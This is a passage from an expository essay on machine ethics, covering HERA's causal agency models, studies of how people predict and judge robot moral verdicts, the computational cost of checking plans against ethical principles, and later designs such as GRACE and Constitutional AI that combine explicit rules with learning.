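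Participants then read the footbridge dilemma and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: that pushing is ethical, that refraining is, that both are, or that neither is. Their predictions depended strongly on which principle the robot had used in the trolley case (F(6,944) = 33.45, p < .0001). Those who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than those who had read either of the other reasons. Participants can't have just repeated the robot's earlier verdict, because the act-deontological robot had also approved of pulling the lever. The 944 error degrees of freedom indicate that the analysis treated each person's four ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is, but the effect is probably large enough to remain significant in a stricter test.

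Contrastive explanations were not significantly better than non-contrastive ones. Krarup and colleagues suggested that people may work out the contrast for themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information.

The experiment shows that people came to understand the robot, which is different from moral learning. The researchers told participants to answer "irrespective of your own moral judgment" and didn't test whether anyone's moral views had changed or become better reasoned. Someone could correctly predict that a utilitarian robot would push the man and still be as sure as before that pushing him would be murder.

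Participants had to use some moral judgment of their own, because the act-deontological explanation was only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. They had to infer that the robot would treat pushing a man off a bridge as inherently bad, and their prediction would have been wrong if the robot's designers had classified pushing as neutral. Krarup and colleagues noted that they had tested only a few principles on one dilemma. They thought the robot might have to explain the principle itself if it had several conditions, as double effect does.

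Students who work with HERA directly have to make more of the moral decisions, because they write the models. In the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session* (2024), students had tutorials, notebooks and two worked examples. One came from an experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues, in which a robot moved in front of stand-ins for people to keep them out of a dangerous area. When two of them were equally far away, the robot could hesitate between them and save neither. The other example was Bob's gift of flowers to Alice. Students then had to implement two of Kant's cases, suicide and the false promise, using the paper in which Bentzen and Lindner formalized Kant's principle.

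Having students describe cases for the robot seems a good exercise, because it shows them how much a verdict depends on the person who describes the case. In the suicide case, for example, they have to decide whether the end of Bob's pain counts as a benefit. They could easily miss that decision if they only read the verdict.

Lindner, Nebel and Müller's *Seminar: Ethics of AI* (2021) at the University of Freiburg was based on reading instead. The reading list paired opposing views, such as an article on the case for robot rights with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's "Robots should be slaves", and a proposal for a Kantian machine with one for a utilitarian robot. Bentzen's paper on double effect was the reading for formal ethics, but the list included no exercise with HERA. A 2019 practical course at the university did direct students to the HERA software, and to the documentation for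 Furhat, a conversational robot.

The materials for these courses don't include data on learning gains, so they don't show whether students learn more from HERA than from a textbook. To find out, a teacher could give one class the software and another the same cases on paper, then compare how well the two classes apply the principles to new dilemmas and recognize the assumptions behind a verdict.

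### Predicting which dilemmas people find hard

In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) used HERA's models to make a prediction about human judgment. They modelled four dilemmas: the trolley problem, the sinking boat, doctors who can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets, and a military that can shoot down a hijacked airplane before terrorists crash it into a populated area.

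The pregnancy case has the same structure as the trolley problem, where the utilitarian and Pareto principles conflict. The airplane case has the same structure as the boat case, where the victim would die anyway and the two principles give the same verdict. Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find a dilemma harder when the two principles conflict.

They tested this with 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw the trolley, pregnancy and boat cases in pairs and chose the case in each pair where the decision was harder, given that they should aim to save lives. They split 30–30 between the trolley and pregnancy cases. Compared with the boat case, 38 found the pregnancy case harder and 44 found the trolley case harder. Participants also rated the difficulty of the case they had chosen on a scale from 0 to 100, but these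 ratings did not differ significantly.

The choices fit the prediction, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Kuhnert and colleagues reported the 38–22 split as significant at the .05 level, but an exact two-sided test gives p ≈ .052. The difference between the trolley and boat dilemmas is much clearer.

In their paper on HERA, Lindner and colleagues wrote that the study showed the two principles disagree in "exactly those cases" that people find difficult. That claim is too strong, because the experiment left out the airplane, so the boat was its only example of a dilemma on which the principles agree. People may have found the boat easier for some unrelated reason. Even if the same pattern held for many more dilemmas, it wouldn't show that people compare the two principles. They might just find it easier to sacrifice someone who is going to die anyway.

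Kuhnert and colleagues called their results preliminary and asked for a replication with a larger sample and more balanced materials. A later conference abstract, *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), appears to report the same experiment, since it also describes 60 participants and the same three dilemmas.

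### Different standards for robots and humans

Even an accurate theory of how people judge each other might not tell a designer how a robot should behave. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged that people may expect different moral decisions from robots than from humans, so existing moral theories may not suit robots. They replied that people can still benefit from discussing dilemmas with a robot. That supports using Immanuel as a conversation partner, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to use HERA to choose a care robot's actions.

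Stellmach and Lindner described earlier experiments in which people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for sacrificing one person to save several, but blamed a human more for making the sacrifice. The difference appeared with mechanical-looking robots but not with humanoid ones. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared participants in the United States and Japan and found that people in both countries judged robots similarly.

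*Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total, found that people do not always prefer utilitarian robots. Earlier studies had found that preference specifically when the alternative was to do nothing. The new experiments removed that alternative, so the robot had to choose whom to rescue. Participants judged it more positively for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who were to blame for the accident.

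A HERA model that gives every life the same utility would recommend saving the two. A modeller could reverse this by giving the innocent person's survival a higher utility than the survival of the other two combined. The modeller can learn from experiments that many people would approve of this, but not whether a rescue robot ought to value people's lives according to their guilt.

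## What explicit principles leave to learning

HERA can't judge a situation until somebody has described it. In 2017, Lindner and colleagues listed having to build each causal agency model by hand as a limitation of their work. Even a small case takes some effort to describe. To represent the trolley problem for a planning program, *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) used four variables, an action, a timed event that moves the trolley, and ten utilities. A care robot makes many choices in a day, and nobody will have thought to model most of them.

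They also named the early models' failure to represent people as a limitation. A model with the consequences "a leg is lost" and "a life is saved" is the same whether one patient loses a leg and survives or a surgeon takes one person's leg to save another. Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian models fixed this a year later by listing whom each event affects, but that gave the modeller even more to write.

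### The cost of judging whole plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and it isn't enough to judge each action separately. A utilitarian robot that did so could never accept a temporary loss, even one that was necessary for a much larger gain later. Lindner and colleagues therefore defined the principles for whole plans and worked out how hard it is to check a given plan against each of them:

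- **Act-deontology** requires only one reading of the plan, so the time grows in proportion to the plan's length.
- **Do-no-harm** requires a search for actions whose omission would have prevented a harm that holds at the end. In the worst case, the program has to try every combination of omissions. Twenty actions allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion.
- **Double effect** requires a similar search because of its rule against bad means. The program deletes combinations of harmful effects and checks whether the plan would still reach the goal.
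- **Utilitarianism** requires comparing the plan's final state with every state that any other plan could reach.
- **The Asimov-inspired principle** requires checking, for each harm at the end, whether any possible plan would have avoided it.

The combinations matter because several actions can produce the same effect. Suppose a plan switches on an electric light and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Deleting either source of light leaves the room lit, so the program can identify illumination as a means to seeing the object only by deleting both. But deleting every occurrence doesn't always work. If the plan presses a toggle switch twice, the light ends up in the same state with both presses as with neither, so only deleting a single press makes a difference.

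Checking a plan against do-no-harm or double effect is co-NP-complete. A program can quickly verify that a given set of omissions would have prevented the harm, which proves the plan impermissible, but no known method can quickly establish in every case that no such set exists. Checking a plan against utilitarianism or the Asimov-inspired principle is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder.

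The proof for utilitarianism starts with any planning puzzle and adds two actions. One is always available and earns a point, while the other earns a second point but becomes available only when the puzzle is solved. A plan that collects just the first point is permissible if and only if the puzzle has no solution. Checking whether the plan is permissible is therefore at least as hard as finding out whether an arbitrary puzzle can be solved.

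These are worst-case results, and a household plan with six actions has only 64 combinations of omissions. The results also concern principles under which only a plan's final state matters. A harm that the robot causes and then repairs doesn't count unless the modeller adds a fact that stays true once any harm has occurred, so a more faithful judgment requires more modelling by hand.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel published a longer version of this analysis in 2020. Stenseke and Balkenius cited it in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* for the contrast between deontology, which a program can check in linear time, and utilitarianism. Their own experiment suggests that learning can reduce the computation needed. They simulated agents in ten situations with consequences valued from −40 to +40, which the agents didn't know in advance. One agent tried every action, then searched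 all the results each time it made a decision. Another also tried every action but stored the best one as a rule for that situation, and it reached the same values with a twentieth of the computation. However, it had to try even the worst actions before it had a rule. This is acceptable only where no action is disastrous, so a care robot couldn't safely learn about medication this way.

### Learning what is good while the principles stay fixed

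Lindner and colleagues offered a partial remedy for hand-built models in 2017. In a doxastic (belief-related) causal agency model, the robot assigns a probability to each of several candidate models, which can differ on which consequences are good. As it watches people praise or sanction things, the robot adjusts these probabilities but not the ethical principles.

Their example is the "cake or death" problem, which they took from Stuart Armstrong. A robot can bake a cake or kill three people, and it doesn't know which is right. A cake is worth +1 or −1 and the three deaths are worth +3 or −3, which gives four models that the robot initially considers equally likely. It assumes that people praise something with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 otherwise, and sanction it with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.2 otherwise.

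The robot first sees somebody praise a cake. It multiplies each model's probability by the probability of that praise under the model, which gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 where cakes are good and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 where they are bad. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. Next, it sees somebody sanction a death and repeats the calculation.

| Model | Cake | Three deaths | At the start | After praise for a cake | After sanction for a death |
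|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | −1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Only cakes good | +1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Only deaths good | −1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Both good | +1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

To find out how strongly it should believe that an action is permissible, the robot adds up the probabilities of the models in which a principle permits it:

| Principle | Action | At the start | After praise for a cake | After sanction for a death |
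|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian | Kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | Bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect | Kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | Bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto | Kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The utilitarian principle compares the two options, and the deaths always outweigh the cake. Baking is therefore better whenever deaths are bad, even if cakes are bad too, since −1 is better than −3, and killing is better whenever deaths are good, even if cakes are also good. Praise for a cake gives the robot no information about deaths, so its belief that baking is permissible stays at 0.50 until it sees the sanction. Double effect instead permits baking exactly when cakes are good, so the praise raises the belief to 0.80 and the sanction leaves it there.

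The Pareto principle permits killing even in the model where both cakes and deaths are bad, because each option has a bad consequence that the other lacks, and the principle doesn't take into account how bad those consequences are. This is why the belief that killing is permissible is still 0.36 at the end.

Lindner and colleagues concluded that utilitarians should find the praise less informative than the sanction, and suggested testing this on people. But the prediction depends on the utilities they chose. If a cake counted for 3 points and the deaths for 1, the praise would change the utilitarian robot's belief about baking exactly as it changes the double-effect robot's.

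The remedy is modest because the robot learns only whether two consequences are good or bad. People still have to supply the candidate models, the sizes of the utilities, the causal equations and the 0.8. The paper also gives no rule for acting on a belief of 0.80, because its aim was to track beliefs about value, not to plan under uncertainty. Lindner and colleagues wanted to extend the method to uncertainty about causes and intentions, and eventually to have robots learn such models by observing actions or talking with people.

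### Lindner's own work on learning

Lindner's later work included more conventional machine learning. Ulm University lists explanations in interactive learning among his interests, and it also lists papers on the subject that he wrote with Jakob Karalus in 2021 and 2022. The two started from TAMER, a framework in which a person watches an agent and rates its actions, and the agent learns to choose actions that should get good ratings. Such training could let novices teach a service robot new tasks, but it is slow, which frustrates the trainer.

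Karalus and Lindner let the trainer add a counterfactual explanation to a rating. The explanation could concern the action (a different action would have been right here) or the state (this action would have been right in a different situation). A single comment could then teach the agent more than a plain "good" or "bad", and in their experiments the agent learned faster.

This research was about how quickly an agent learns a task, not about right and wrong. A related 2021 paper with Amar Halilovic dealt with robots that learn to navigate among people, where manners matter, but that is still some way from moral dilemmas. The work does show that Lindner did not object to learning itself. It also has people give reasons to the machine, the reverse of his earlier work with Immanuel.

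### The case for learned values

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act according to human values. A machine that learns those values from examples doesn't need anyone to list the actions, consequences and utilities for each case. It can also respond to situations that nobody foresaw, whereas HERA can't evaluate a situation until it has a model of it. The designers of Mr. Smith's robot might model the lie about the junkyard, but they won't model every half-truth about his medication, his visitors or the weather.

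Even some advocates of explicit reasoning accept much of this. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues wrote that purely rule-based systems need a fixed set of rules that captures the full moral complexity of a context in advance, which is hardly possible for general-purpose AI. They acknowledged that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour, has worked in practice in language models. They also discussed Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, which predicted such judgments very accurately but showed systematic biases.

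The main reply is that learning what people do or approve of doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) pointed out that "values" can mean either what people prefer or principles that someone can defend with reasons. A machine that learns people's preferences and treats them as such principles derives an "ought" from an "is". Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to post racist and misogynistic messages when those users did.

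Cleaner data would help, but Kim and colleagues thought it couldn't solve the problem. People act on prejudices they don't notice, and studies have found that bias and irrelevant factors can sway professional ethicists' judgments too. Deciding which data count as clean also requires a principle that doesn't come from the data. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever they are, would require justifying that premise.

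The cake-or-death robot is open to the same objection. At the end of the example, it believes with probability 0.20 that deaths are good. If it then saw people praise a death twice, that probability would rise to 0.50 and then to 0.80, and the robot would be just as confident that the utilitarian principle permitted killing. The principle of double effect wouldn't correct values learned from the wrong people, because it forbids bad means and bad intentions, and the robot would no longer regard the deaths as bad.

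A defender of the robot could answer that it treats praise only as fallible evidence of goodness. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but the designers supplied the assumption that people usually praise what is good, and that assumption is itself a moral premise. The objection from Kim and colleagues therefore shows that learning values depends on a premise about whose approval counts, which somebody has to state and defend, but it doesn't rule out such learning.

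Explicit principles need a defence too. Kim and colleagues gave only brief reasons for the three they used (generalization, maximizing utility and respect for autonomy), and said they weren't trying to convince readers of the Kantian tradition behind them. Their argument shows that observation isn't enough, but not that any particular formula is correct.

Their own proposal uses learning only for facts. A principle yields a "test proposition" that must be true for an action to be ethical, and data show whether it is. Suppose an ambulance uses its siren whenever that would get it to its destination sooner, even when there is no emergency. Under the generalization principle, this policy is ethical only if sirens would still save time if every ambulance followed it. If data show that drivers would start to ignore the sirens, the policy fails. People's opinions can also matter as facts. Pulling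 into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where drivers don't expect it, but may be acceptable where they do.

This "hybrid" of rules and learning respects the distinction between "is" and "ought" better than the 2017 extension of HERA, in which the robot learns what is good. But it requires people to supply all the moral content themselves.

### Recent designs that combine reasons and learning

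In two designs that appeared after Lindner's death, a machine learns explicit moral rules from people who correct it and give their reasons. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a prototype that learns this way. A simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge, where it may push people into the water or encounter people drowning. At first, it ignores a drowning person and continues its delivery. A "moral judge" then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule that a person in the water is a reason to rescue them. It can also learn from such corrections which rule takes priority when two conflict.

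A separate reasoning unit stores the rules where people can read them, and trained components carry them out. A filter can block any movement that would push someone off the bridge, and a neural network can learn how to perform a rescue. The judge that gives the robot feedback could be a group of people with a stake in its behaviour, but in the experiments it was a program with its own rules. The experiments therefore show that the robot can learn rules from feedback, but not that real people would give consistent feedback or good reasons.

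A moral rule can be easy to read and still be a bad rule. Dargasz suggested that a robot that had learned to prioritize rescue, and so pushed one person off a bridge to save another from drowning, would arguably be reasoning soundly. The principle of double effect would forbid the push if the model classified pushing as inherently bad, as Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel did in their version of the footbridge dilemma. Neither system can determine which answer is right, but an observer can see which rule produced each answer.

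GRACE, the 2026 design by Jahn and colleagues, applies a similar idea to AI agents of almost any kind, including language models. A "moral module" uses explicit rules and priorities to determine which types of action are permissible. The agent then chooses a specific action, and a "guard" blocks it if it doesn't fit a permissible type. A "moral advisor", who may be a user, an overseer or a committee of experts, corrects the rules case by case.

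In the paper's example, a therapy assistant starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Because the patient's location is private, the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk, so the module adds a rule to report such risks, which overrides privacy. Later, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The reporting rule now conflicts with the rule to follow the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. The module permits both reporting and not reporting, and the language model chooses between them.

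This is a weakness in the design because the hardest decision goes to the component whose reasoning is least open to inspection. Lindner and his co-authors had proposed that a robot ask people what they think when its principles conflict. An assistant may not have time for that in an emergency, but its designers could choose a safe default in advance.

The objection about "is" and "ought" has less force against these two designs than against learning from behaviour, because the judge or advisor tells the machine what it should have done and why, so the machine doesn't have to infer a norm from what people do. But the result depends on the advisor's judgment, and neither design provides a way to check that the advisor is right. Jahn and colleagues also noted that the guard's checks can be "probabilistic at best" in some settings. The full system was still under development, so there was no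 evidence yet about how reliably it works.

Developers can also train a language model on a written constitution. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its answers using the constitution's principles, and further training reinforces the answers that fit them best. The company chooses the principles, though it can consult the public. If it publishes them, anyone can read and dispute them, as with HERA's formulas. But the principles affect behaviour only through training, and no separate program applies them to each decision. Jahn and colleagues called the approach promising but objected that it relies on black-box neural reasoning and has no transparent way to justify what the model does.

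A language model with a written constitution largely avoids the need to model situations by hand, because it can respond to an ordinary description of almost any situation. But it lacks HERA's connection between verdict and reason, because a sentence it cites from its constitution may or may not have influenced its answer. Testers can measure how often the model's behaviour fits the constitution, but they can't tell from the text alone whether it fits in every case.

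The two approaches could be combined. Jahn and colleagues suggested that a constitution written through public deliberation could act as GRACE's moral advisor. A person or a trained system would have to translate the constitution's sentences into formal rules and decide which facts trigger them, much as HERA's modellers do by hand.
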